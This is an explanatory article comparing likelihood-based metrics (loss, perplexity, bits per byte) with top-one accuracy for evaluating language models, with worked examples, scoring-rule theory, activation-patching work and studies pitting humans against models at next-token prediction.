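# Likelihood of the Correct Answer and Top-One Accuracy as Measures of Language Models

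## What the two metrics measure and how they are computed

A language model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often a hundred thousand or more. A chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, choosing one and adding it to the text.

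Both metrics compare a model's next-token prediction with a known correct token. The likelihood of the correct answer is the probability the model gave to that token. Top-one accuracy is the fraction of predictions in which the correct token had the highest probability in the whole vocabulary.

Both metrics have long been used in the field. *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021) names perplexity, a form of the likelihood, and top-k accuracy as the two common measures of a language model's quality. Top-k accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the k most probable, so top-one accuracy is the strictest version. The right k depends on the product. When an e-mail program offers to finish a sentence, the first guess must be right, while for a phone keyboard the top three guesses matter as well.

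Better models usually score higher on both metrics, but the two metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders because their formulas differ.

### From logits to probabilities

For every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$, the network computes a raw score $z_v$, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

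$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far. The result is the vocabulary distribution, a list of probabilities that sum to one.

If a model with a three-token vocabulary produces logits of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the correct token is the one with logit 1, its likelihood is 0.245 and the prediction counts as incorrect for top-one accuracy.

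The likelihood is the correct token's entry in the model's list of token probabilities, and top-one accuracy depends only on whether that entry is the largest. For example, a likelihood of 0.30 counts as a hit if seven other tokens have probability 0.10 each, but as a miss if one other token has the remaining 0.70.

### Likelihood, loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Most answers are longer than one token. Under the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Neubig, 2017) uses the example "she went home". Its probability is that of "she" at the start, times that of "went" after "she", times that of "home" after "she went", times that of an end-of-sentence symbol after all three. Without the end symbol, the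 product would be the probability that a sentence begins with those words.

For an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, the likelihood is

$$L(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the correct answer before position $t$. To compute it, the evaluator feeds the correct answer into the model and reads off the probability of each token in turn, whatever the model itself would have written. The name for this is teacher forcing. Ding (2026), in *JET*, a system that uses language models to choose among fixed answers, scores answers this way, with the full vocabulary in the denominator and no sampling. Ding leaves out the end symbol that Neubig puts in, which is a reminder that two people can both report "the likelihood of the answer" and mean slightly different numbers.

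Products of many probabilities shrink fast, to the point where ordinary computer arithmetic loses them. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes the result positive. This is the negative log-likelihood, or loss:

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Lower is better. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.91. Longer texts pile up more loss, so evaluators usually divide by the number of tokens. The exponential of that average is the perplexity:

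$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\text{NLL}}{m}\right)$$

A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every step, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of 20. Neubig describes perplexity as the average number of random picks from the model's distribution needed to hit the correct word. He says one reason it is popular in research papers is that the numbers are bigger and the differences between models are easier to see. Perplexity and mean loss always rank models in the same order on the same tokens.

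"On the same tokens" is a real restriction. Models from different developers cut text up differently, and a per-token average depends on the cuts. Suppose two models give the string "she went home" the same total loss of 12, but one model splits it into three tokens and the other into four. Their mean losses are 4 and 3, and their perplexities 54.6 and 20.1, although they predicted the string equally well. The usual repair is to divide by something that belongs to the text, namely its length in bytes. Bits per byte is

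$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{B \ln 2}$$

where $B$ is the number of bytes and the factor $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms into bits. The string has 13 bytes, so both models score 1.33.

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, used bits per byte only where they had to, for instance with models that other people had already trained. They consider dividing by bytes a partial solution and think it is better to give all the models one vocabulary. They also warn against reading perplexity as a measure of knowledge. One model had a perplexity of 14 on a collection of academic papers and 391,171 on arXiv papers in another collection, and they point out that such gaps can come from file processing rather than the papers' content.

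### Three kinds of accuracy

Over $N$ predictions, with correct tokens $y_1$ to $y_N$, top-one accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{v \in V}\, p(v \mid x_i) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the most probable token is the correct one and 0 otherwise. Inan and colleagues give an example with the sentence "This is the first step of our approach". Their model's top predictions for its eight positions were "Have is a first step of my method". Four of the eight words match ("is", "first", "step" and "of"), so accuracy is 50%. Predicting "my" instead of "our" lowers accuracy as much as predicting an unrelated word would.

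Two other quantities often go by the plain name of accuracy.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct option scores highest among the listed options. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which an option's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The comparison ignores everything outside the list. In an example of Ding's, two candidate answers have likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum gives the choice-normalised probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25. The first answer now scores 0.75 even though the model put 92% of its probability on other outputs, and that score depends on the likelihoods of the wrong options as much as on that of the right one. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests with lettered answers. Any probability the model puts on spaces, punctuation or the opening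 words of an explanation lowers the raw probability of the letter but not the normalised probability.

Exact match applies to text that the model generates. *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025) uses the simplest definition, under which an answer is correct only if all its tokens match the reference. The score therefore depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the answer matches if and only if every reference token is the most probable one at its step. This is equivalent to 100% top-one accuracy on the answer's tokens.

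Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the answer with the highest likelihood. Suppose the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, and no continuation of "a" gets more than 0.5. It gives "b" 0.4, and one continuation of "b" gets 0.9. The greedy answer starts with "a" and has a likelihood of at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the answer that starts with "b" has a likelihood of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the "b" answer is correct, the model fails exact match even though the correct answer has the highest likelihood.

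Averaging over a long answer can also hide an error. Say a model has to copy a string of 1,000 characters and gives 999 of them a probability of 0.999 but the last one 0.001. The mean loss is 0.008 and the perplexity is 1.008, which is almost perfect, but the copy is wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that such cases are unavoidable for a broad class of Transformers, the standard design of language models. If such a model confidently copies some infinite string of bits up to any length, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity. The researchers tested a string of zeros and the same string with a one at the end. As the strings got longer, the chance that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, would reproduce the final one fell sharply, while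 the log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together.

The total loss, which is not divided by length, is less misleading. In the 1,000-character example, the likelihood of the whole correct string is about 0.0004, which reflects how unlikely the model was to write it. But total loss grows with the length of the answer, so evaluators who compare answers of different lengths often divide by length anyway.

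Computing a likelihood requires the model's probabilities, whereas exact match requires only its text. Providers of commercial models sometimes restrict access to these probabilities, which limits the choice of metric. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could get log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, and none from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the two reasoning models in the study.

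### Four questions, three models

The table shows three invented models, A, B and C, that each answered the same four questions with a single token. Columns Q1 to Q4 show the probability each model gave to the correct token. A and B gave some wrong token a higher probability than the correct one on Q3 and Q4, and C did so only on Q4.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Top-one accuracy | Mean probability | Mean loss | Perplexity |
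|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.368 | 1.56 | 4.7 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.563 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.001 | 75% | 0.383 | 2.23 | 9.3 |

B gave the correct token more probability than A did on every question, and its loss is a little over half of A's. A and B have the same accuracy because the correct token has the same rank in both on every question.

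C has the best accuracy and the worst loss. It gives the correct token a probability of 0.51 on three questions but only 0.001 on the fourth, which accounts for 77% of its total loss. If C had given that token 0.02, as A did, it would still have got the question wrong, but its mean loss would have been 1.48, lower than A's. How much that difference should matter depends on the use. In a medical system it might be the most important number in the table, but for an e-mail program that shows one suggestion it's irrelevant.

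The mean probability gives a third result, with C ahead of A at 0.383 to 0.368. Both the mean probability and the mean loss come from the same four likelihoods. The mean loss averages their logarithms, which amounts to taking a geometric mean, and a geometric mean falls sharply when one factor is tiny. An arithmetic mean barely changes. Cutting the last probability from 0.02 to 0.001 lowers C's mean probability by less than 0.005. A report that a model "assigns higher probability to the correct answer" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of average.

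If a model samples its answer from its own distribution instead of taking the top token, its probability of answering correctly is the likelihood of the correct token. The arithmetic mean of these likelihoods is therefore the model's expected accuracy under sampling. Over these four questions, it is 36.8% for A and 38.3% for C, so C leads by 1.5 points, compared with 25 points under greedy decoding.

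Veličković and colleagues worked out how far such reversals can go, using a simplified model that faces two-way choices and always has the same confidence $c$ in its pick. With accuracy $a$, the mean loss is

$$-a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61. A model with a confidence of 0.95 needs an accuracy of 81% to match that loss, so at 80% accuracy it has a worse perplexity than the first model even though it makes a third fewer mistakes. Low confidence can also give the more accurate model a higher loss. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.55, while one with 77% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 has a slightly lower loss of 0.54.

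These are toy numbers, but the team also found the effect in a trained model. They trained a small Transformer to say whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, loss and accuracy agreed well, with a correlation of −0.94 across the saved copies. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities because it was confident even when wrong, and confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. One toy task can't show how common this is in large models, but it does suggest looking for the effect on material unlike the training data.

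### Temperature, and how far the metrics can drift apart

A user can also change a model's confidence with one setting, the temperature, which is a positive number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A temperature of 0.5 changes the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Top-one accuracy does not change with temperature, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order.

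Lowering the temperature does change the loss, which falls from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first token is correct and rises from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second is. Assuming that one of those two is always correct, the lower temperature gives a lower average loss only when the first is correct more than about 74% of the time. Temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, so two models can differ in likelihood simply because one has a better-judged level of confidence. Veličković and colleagues also treat a change in temperature as a change in confidence.

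(Temperature can affect accuracy if the evaluator lets the model draw its answer at random, since it changes how often the draw lands on the top token. *MORABLES* notes that scoring the written token and scoring the most probable option give the same result at a temperature of zero, where the draw is no longer random.)

Likelihood and accuracy can diverge only so far on one prediction. If the correct token has a probability above one half, it must rank first, because all the others together have less than one half. Below one half, it may not rank first, but it can do so with a probability barely more than one divided by the vocabulary size if the rest of the probability is spread evenly over the other tokens. In a vocabulary of 100,000, that is a probability of about 0.00001, which gives a loss of 11.5 even though the prediction counts as correct.

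The mean loss on a whole test also sets a lower bound on top-one accuracy. In every miss, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or one bit. The share of misses therefore can't exceed the mean loss in bits. For example, a model with a mean loss of 0.1 bits per token has a top-one accuracy of at least 90%. Above one bit, the bound guarantees nothing about accuracy, so Model B could have missed all four questions with its mean loss of 1.26 bits. Accuracy doesn't set an upper bound on mean loss, because the loss on a single miss can be arbitrarily large.

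### Why the log score rewards honest probabilities

Statisticians developed a theory of such measures long before neural language models existed, because weather forecasters needed one. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a forecast against the outcome, such as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain on a day when it rains. A badly chosen rule can reward forecasters for saying something other than what they believe.

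The statistician I. J. Good addressed the problem in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published in 1952 and reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. The reprint's abstract describes a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentions a connection with information theory. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic score back to Good's paper. Their paper is the standard reference on the subject and is usually cited in its 2007 journal version. They call a scoring rule proper if, given what the forecaster believes, no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true probabilities. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

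A forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.70 but can announce any probability. The table shows the forecaster's expected score for three announcements under three scoring rules. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the linear score is that probability itself, and the zero-one score is 1 if the outcome announced as more likely happened and 0 if not. Higher scores are better under all three rules.

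| Announced chance of rain | Log score | Linear score | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −0.685 | 0.504 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 (honest) | −0.611 | 0.580 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | −1.389 | 0.696 | 0.70 |

Only the log score singles out the honest answer. The general argument is short. If the true probabilities are $q$ and the announced ones are $p$, the expected log score falls short of the honest one by

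$$\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. Any departure from the truth costs something.

Accuracy is the zero-one score averaged over many cases. Gneiting and Raftery class this score as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities, but any other forecast with the same favourite does equally well, so a forecaster marked on accuracy has no reason to distinguish 51% from 99%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) still treats the zero-one score and the log score as the two canonical proper scoring rules for the output of language models.

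The linear score is improper because, as the table shows, it rewards a forecaster for exaggerating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the same contrast to introduce the log score, explaining that paying experts the probability they gave to the outcome is improper, while paying them its logarithm is proper. This is relevant to models A and C, because a model trained to maximise mean probability, rather than mean log-probability, would do best to put all its probability on its most likely token.

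*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most recent work flips the sign and minimises the score, as language-model researchers do with loss. The log score depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next, which suits a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. According to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), every proper rule with that property is equivalent to the log score. The same paper connects the log score to maximum likelihood, the usual way of training language models. So the usual training objective favours probabilities that match how often each token actually comes next, at least on text like the training text.

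Critics complain that the log score has no lower bound, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. The softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can come close enough to pull an average down sharply, as it does for model C. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the log score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Others can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, summed over the options. It too is strictly proper, and it never exceeds 2 on a single question. If each of the four questions had just two possible answers, the mean Brier scores would be 0.60 for B, 0.86 for C and 0.91 for A, with lower better, which puts C ahead of A again. Strict propriety guarantees that forecasters get their best expected score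 only by reporting the probabilities they believe, but two strictly proper rules can still rank a pair of imperfect models differently.

### Token probability as an instrument

Because likelihood is finer-grained, it also helps detect small effects of a change made inside a model. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied how language models look things up in a text. They built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks in which the model must retrieve one item from its context, such as the name of the city in a story. Each answer is a single token, so the next-token distribution contains everything they needed to measure.

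A language model processes text in a stack of layers. The researchers ran the model on a text followed by a question, such as "What is the city of the story?", and saved its internal state at the last token of a middle layer. Then they ran it on a different text and question, and replaced the state at the same position and layer with the saved one. If the middle layers hold the question and the later layers retrieve the answer, the patched model should answer the first question about the second text.

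In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), overwriting the state with one from another text before layer 13 made no difference, and the model still answered the original question about the original story. Overwriting it after layer 27 produced the answer from the other text. When the state was overwritten around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the other text's question using the original story, as accurately as it had answered ordinary questions.

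Variengien and Winsor used accuracy as their main measure of whether a model could do a task, and kept only the pairs of model and task with an accuracy above 70%. To judge the transplants, they instead used the mean probability of the expected token, divided by the model's normal mean probability on that task, because accuracy doesn't record the margin by which a token comes first. Suppose a transplant cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.63. The token still comes first because its probability is above one half, so accuracy doesn't change, but the normalised probability drops to 70%.

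Across 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, the patched models kept at least 70% of the normal probability in 98 of the 106 pairs. The measure is a linear score, which makes it an improper scoring rule for forecasts. That does little harm here because each model is compared with itself before and after patching. The softmax is a bigger problem because it turns large changes in the logits into small changes in probability near 0 and 1, so the researchers also reported differences between logits.

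The researchers used accuracy again when they tried the method on a practical problem. They added distracting text to the stories that led the models to name the wrong city, then transplanted the question from one clean example that a person had checked. With the distractor that misled Pythia-12b most often, the transplant raised the share of correct answers from 15.5% to 97.5%.

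## People against language models at predicting the next token

Researchers can read a language model's probabilities directly, but they have to estimate a person's. One commonly cited figure for human performance was therefore little better than a guess. In a 2020 talk, Steve Omohundro put people at a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the 12 to a 2017 study in which participants rated how human sentences looked, on a scale from 0 to 3, and made no predictions. The 2017 researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models, then extended it far beyond their data to estimate human perplexity.

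Shlegeris and his colleagues, most of them at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, built two online games to measure people directly, one for each metric. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores don't show how people compare with current models. The difficulties they ran into still matter because they affect any attempt to get a likelihood from a person.

### Naming one token

Accuracy came first because it is much easier to collect. The game used tokens from GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000. People can't state a probability for each of them, but they can name the token they think most likely.

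Sixty people were paid $30 an hour to predict tokens in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They were staff or advisers of the lab, or members of a Facebook group. Each person went through a random passage, guessing the next token and then seeing the correct one. They made 18,530 guesses, with an average accuracy of 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same material, and GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, scored higher than every person.

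Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and they ended up between 26% and 32%. (Five hours is not a lot of practice, of course.)

A better objection is that people don't think in tokens. The website blocked guesses that weren't valid tokens, and the researchers excluded the 6.3% of cases where the answer was a token players couldn't type, such as a line break. But players still had to guess where GPT-2's vocabulary cuts a word. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They could not say why. Tokenization may have been holding the players back, or the filter may have removed many rare names, which models know and people don't. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the same doubt about the whole comparison, since a model's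 lead may partly reflect how much general knowledge it can store.

An experiment with whole words avoids the tokenization problem. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), 50 people tried to predict each of the roughly 5,000 words in a 30-minute podcast. The average person was right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time.

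Shlegeris and colleagues cite the 28% as the accuracy of an "ensemble of 50 humans", but it is the average accuracy of 50 individuals. Goldstein and colleagues also report that people and GPT-2 were both right on 27.6% of the words, only people on 9.2%, and only GPT-2 on 8.4%, which adds up to 36.8% for people and 36.0% for GPT-2. Since the average individual scored 28%, the 36.8% must be the accuracy of the group's most common guess. GPT-2 was therefore more accurate than the average person but only about as accurate as fifty people voting, even though the people had at most ten words of the story on the screen and GPT-2 had up to 1,024 tokens.

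### Estimating a person's perplexity from pairs of tokens

Shlegeris and colleagues worried that accuracy might understate models' lead over people, because models learn to give good probabilities to all the tokens that might come next. They tried to estimate human perplexity with a second game, which relied on people being able to compare two tokens even if they can't rate 50,000.

Call the true next token $y$, and let $h(x)$ be the probability a person gives to any token $x$. Suppose the person can say how likely $x$ is relative to $y$, which gives the ratio $r(x) = h(x)/h(y)$. All the probabilities sum to one, so the ratios sum to $1/h(y)$, and therefore

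$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_{x} r(x)}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens, a person might judge the second token half as likely as the true one and the third a quarter as likely. The ratios 1, 0.5 and 0.25 sum to 1.75, so the person's probability for the true token is 1/1.75, or 0.571. The person doesn't have to state this probability or know which token is the true one.

A real vocabulary would need some 50,000 comparisons for each prediction. Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, though, so the researchers estimated it by importance sampling. They let a small model, GPT-2-small, propose the alternatives, and corrected for the fact that it proposes some tokens more often than others. If $g(x)$ is the model's probability for $x$, then

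$$\frac{h(y)}{g(y)} \approx \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g(y)}{g(x_i)}\, r(x_i)\right)^{-1}$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens the model proposed. In the example, let the model's probabilities be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three possible terms are then 1, 0.833 and 0.625, and their average, weighted by how often the model proposes each token, is 0.875. The inverse is 1.143, which is indeed 0.571 divided by 0.5. Minus the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over many contexts, gives the person's loss less the model's. The model's own loss is known, so adding it back gives the human loss and hence the perplexity.

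The players saw up to 120 tokens of a web page and two candidates for the next token, one real and one from GPT-2-small. They then estimated the probability that the first was real. An answer of 80% means the player finds the first token four times as likely as the second.

There is a catch, because a clever player can exploit knowing where the fake came from. Someone who thought GPT-2-small wrote exactly like the internet should answer 50% every time, whatever they thought of the two tokens, and the researchers would learn nothing. So they weighted the reward. For candidates $A$ and $B$ and a stated probability $p$ for $A$, the player earned $g(A)\ln p$ if $A$ was real and $g(B)\ln(1-p)$ if $B$ was. From the player's point of view, the chance that $A$ is real and $B$ the fake is proportional to $h(A)\,g(B)$. Multiplied by the weight $g(A)$, this becomes $h(A)\,g(A)\,g(B)$. The same steps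 for $B$ give $h(B)\,g(A)\,g(B)$. The factor $g(A)\,g(B)$ appears in both and cancels, and since the log score is strictly proper, the best answer is

$$p = \frac{h(A)}{h(A)+h(B)}$$

which contains nothing about GPT-2-small. In practice the players saw a rescaled version in which answering 50% always earned zero.

Fifty-four people took part and made 1,640 comparisons. Their estimated perplexity was higher than that of the GPT-2 models.

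### How far to trust the human perplexity

The estimate rests on only 120 contexts, and loss varies a lot from token to token. The error bars that Shlegeris and colleagues published cover only this source of error. The method also assumes that all people share one set of probabilities, so that answers from different players can be added together.

The sum is heavy-tailed, so rare terms can be enormous. Say the model gives the true token 0.5 and some other token 0.001, while people find the two equally likely. The other token contributes a term of 500, but has only about a 1% chance of appearing in ten draws. Most of the time the sum is therefore too small, and so is the estimate of human loss. To measure this error, the researchers applied the method to a tiny model whose true loss they knew. With about 40 draws per context, the estimate was up to half a bit too low. The players supplied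 only about ten draws per context, so the estimate of their loss may be further off. Because this error makes people's loss look lower than it is, it can't explain why they did worse than the models.

Other problems push the result in the opposite direction. The website offered only 11 answers, from 1% to 99%, so a player who was certain could claim odds of 99 to 1 at most. If this limit applied across the whole vocabulary, each of 50,000 wrong tokens would count as at least 1/99 as likely as the right one. The ratios would sum to more than 500, so even a perfect player's probability for the right token couldn't exceed 0.2%. The actual effect was much smaller because unlikely tokens seldom come up in ten draws. The researchers also rounded the models' answers to the same 11 values to make the comparison fairer. Even coarser rounding made the models' scores much worse but barely changed the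 people's, which suggests that the players' answers weren't very precise to begin with.

The most serious problem is calibration. Some players found the scoring confusing, and people generally aren't practised at telling 90% from 99%. Such errors greatly worsen a player's log score, even if the player has an excellent sense of what comes next. The researchers accept that poor calibration, rather than poor knowledge of language, probably explains part of the high human perplexity. Top-one accuracy doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on confidence.

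The paper is not entirely consistent about how small a model must be for people to match it. In the abstract, people lose to GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large, but in the discussion they lose to GPT-2-small, which is several times smaller. Given the above, the abstract's claim is safer.

### Counting many people's answers

Psychologists have an older way to get probabilities from people, called the cloze task. They ask many people to complete a sentence and treat the share who give a word as that word's probability. No one has to state a number, so the estimates don't depend on anyone's calibration. The comparisons with language models published in 2026 mostly use cloze data.

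People's guesses are usually too few to measure low probabilities. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) used English texts with roughly 40 to 90 answers per word. Often nobody had guessed the word that came next, which makes its probability zero and its loss infinite. To avoid this, Nair and Oh added one to the word's count and a constant $V$ to the total. They chose $V = 200$, so with 40 answers, a word nobody guessed gets a probability of 1/240 and a loss of 5.5. With $V = 2000$, which they also tried, the loss is 7.6. Even with $V = 200$, a word that all 40 people guessed gets only 41/240, or 17%. Nair and Oh wanted to predict how long readers spend on each word, and they found that $V$ made little difference to that. But a human perplexity calculated from such data would depend largely on the researcher's choice of $V$.

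They also tested how much the coarseness of the human counts matters. GPT-2's exact probabilities predicted reading times better than the human counts did on four of six measures. When they replaced those probabilities with counts, drawing as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers, GPT-2's advantage disappeared. So at least some of the apparent difference between people and models can come from comparing exact probabilities with counts from a small number of human answers.

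Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, changed what counts as the right answer. They scored models on the words people give, not on the word in some original text. Their data had at least 100 answers for each of 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". (People's favourite was "hive".) They tested the Pythia models, an open family that differs mainly in size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The larger ones generally matched people's rankings better, but even the best gave people's answers too little probability. A word that three in four people wrote got about 0.25. Accuracy alone could miss a shortfall of that size, because a word with a probability of 0.25 can easily still be the model's first choice. (In this case the ranks were off too, with the model placing people's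 likely answers too low.)

Current models predict the next word of ordinary text far better than readers do, with little left to dispute. Oh and Linzen (2026) treat this as established in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. Their evidence is indirect and comes from reading times. Up to about 2022, models that gave the next word a higher probability also predicted reading times better. With stronger models the relationship reversed, because they give high probabilities to words that slow human readers down. Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model can therefore complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", where many readers could only expect some city or other. It can also recall a word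 from thousands of words earlier.

None of these three papers repeats the web-text games with a current model. GPT-3 was nearly twice as accurate as the players, so a repeat would hardly change the conclusion, though it would be interesting to see how well a crowd could predict the next token.

### Why accuracy can separate models better

Likelihood uses more information than accuracy, but it doesn't always need less data to tell two models apart, as a table in the paper by Shlegeris and colleagues shows. They wanted to know whether the open models had done well only because they had seen some of the web pages in training. So they scored three models on the first 256 tokens of 1,024 random passages from the Pile, the collection those models had trained on, and did this for both its training part and its validation part, which is held back from training. The intervals in the table are two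 standard errors either side.

| Model | Perplexity, validation | Accuracy, validation | Perplexity, training | Accuracy, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 29.3 ± 11.2 | 0.483 ± 0.009 | 22.8 ± 1.6 | 0.481 ± 0.009 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 17.8 ± 7.8 | 0.547 ± 0.009 | 12.9 ± 0.9 | 0.545 ± 0.009 |
| GPT-J-6B | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 0.580 ± 0.009 | 9.6 ± 0.6 | 0.579 ± 0.009 |

On the validation text, the models' accuracy intervals are all well separated, but the perplexity intervals of neighbouring models overlap. Assuming the errors are independent, the two smaller models are 10 standard errors apart on accuracy and only 1.7 on perplexity. On the training text, they are about 10 standard errors apart on both measures. Accuracy barely changed between the two samples, but the smallest model's perplexity interval was seven times as wide on one sample as on the other.

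This happens because log loss has a heavy tail, with no upper limit on the loss from a single miss. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, for example, 495 might have a loss of 0.2, another 495 a loss of 1.8, and the last ten a loss of 15, which means the model gave each of those ten a probability of about one in three million. Those ten tokens make up 1% of the text but contribute 13% of the total loss and 75% of the variance, which sets the width of the interval. They can change accuracy by at most one percentage point.

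*When Mean CE Fails* (2026) reports that a heavy tail of high-loss tokens can dominate a model's average loss on real text. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found that a few extreme values, among tokens such as variable names and literals, dominated perplexity in program code. An extreme value may come from something that is truly hard to predict, or just from odd formatting or a rare name. The code study capped the values at the 80th percentile. *When Mean CE Fails* suggests reporting the median loss for typical tokens and the 95th percentile to monitor the tail. Replacing the mean with the median alone would be risky, because a model could give the hardest 49% of tokens practically no probability without changing its median.

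The tail in the table seems to consist of very little text. The validation intervals are so wide that the researchers must have computed a perplexity for each passage and then averaged the perplexities. One passage with a perplexity of about 5,700, perhaps a page of random characters, would then be enough to widen the smallest model's interval to ±11.2. It would also raise the average by 5.5, which is most of the difference between the model's two perplexities. The same calculation works for the other two models if their perplexities on that passage are about 4,000 and 2,200. This is a reconstruction from the printed figures, and two such passages would fit nearly as well. If it is right, much of the tail's effect comes from the exponential. A perplexity of 5,700 is a loss of 8.6 per token, compared with roughly 3 for ordinary text. If the researchers had averaged the losses first and exponentiated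 at the end, that passage would have moved the mean loss by less than 0.01.

The intervals also make the comparison look worse than it is, because all three models read the same passages. A strange passage is strange for every model, and its effect largely cancels when one subtracts one model's score from another's on each passage. For two models' scores $A$ and $B$ on the same items,

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

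Separate intervals leave out the last term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it takes no extra data, and gives an example in which the variance falls from 1/6 to 1/9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison for the same reason. If a single odd passage caused the wide perplexity intervals here, pairing would have helped far more than in that example. The two smaller models differ in perplexity by 11.4, with an interval of ±13.7 from separate errors, but paired errors would reduce it to about ±3.5. The two larger models differ by 5.3, and a similar paired interval would be enough to distinguish them too. Even so, an interval that depends on one passage deserves some suspicion. Pairing also narrows the intervals for accuracy, but those were already narrow enough to distinguish the models.

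Pairing can't help when the metrics disagree for a reason other than noise. *Stop Jostling* (2026) describes a training method, meant for languages with little training text, that stops pushing down the probability of an irrelevant token once it falls below a threshold. This leaves many irrelevant tokens with slightly too much probability, which together reduces the probability of the correct token. The ordinary model had better perplexity, but the models trained with the threshold ranked the correct token higher, even in languages with plenty of text. Lowering the temperature usually improved the threshold models' perplexity, because it shrinks those small probabilities.

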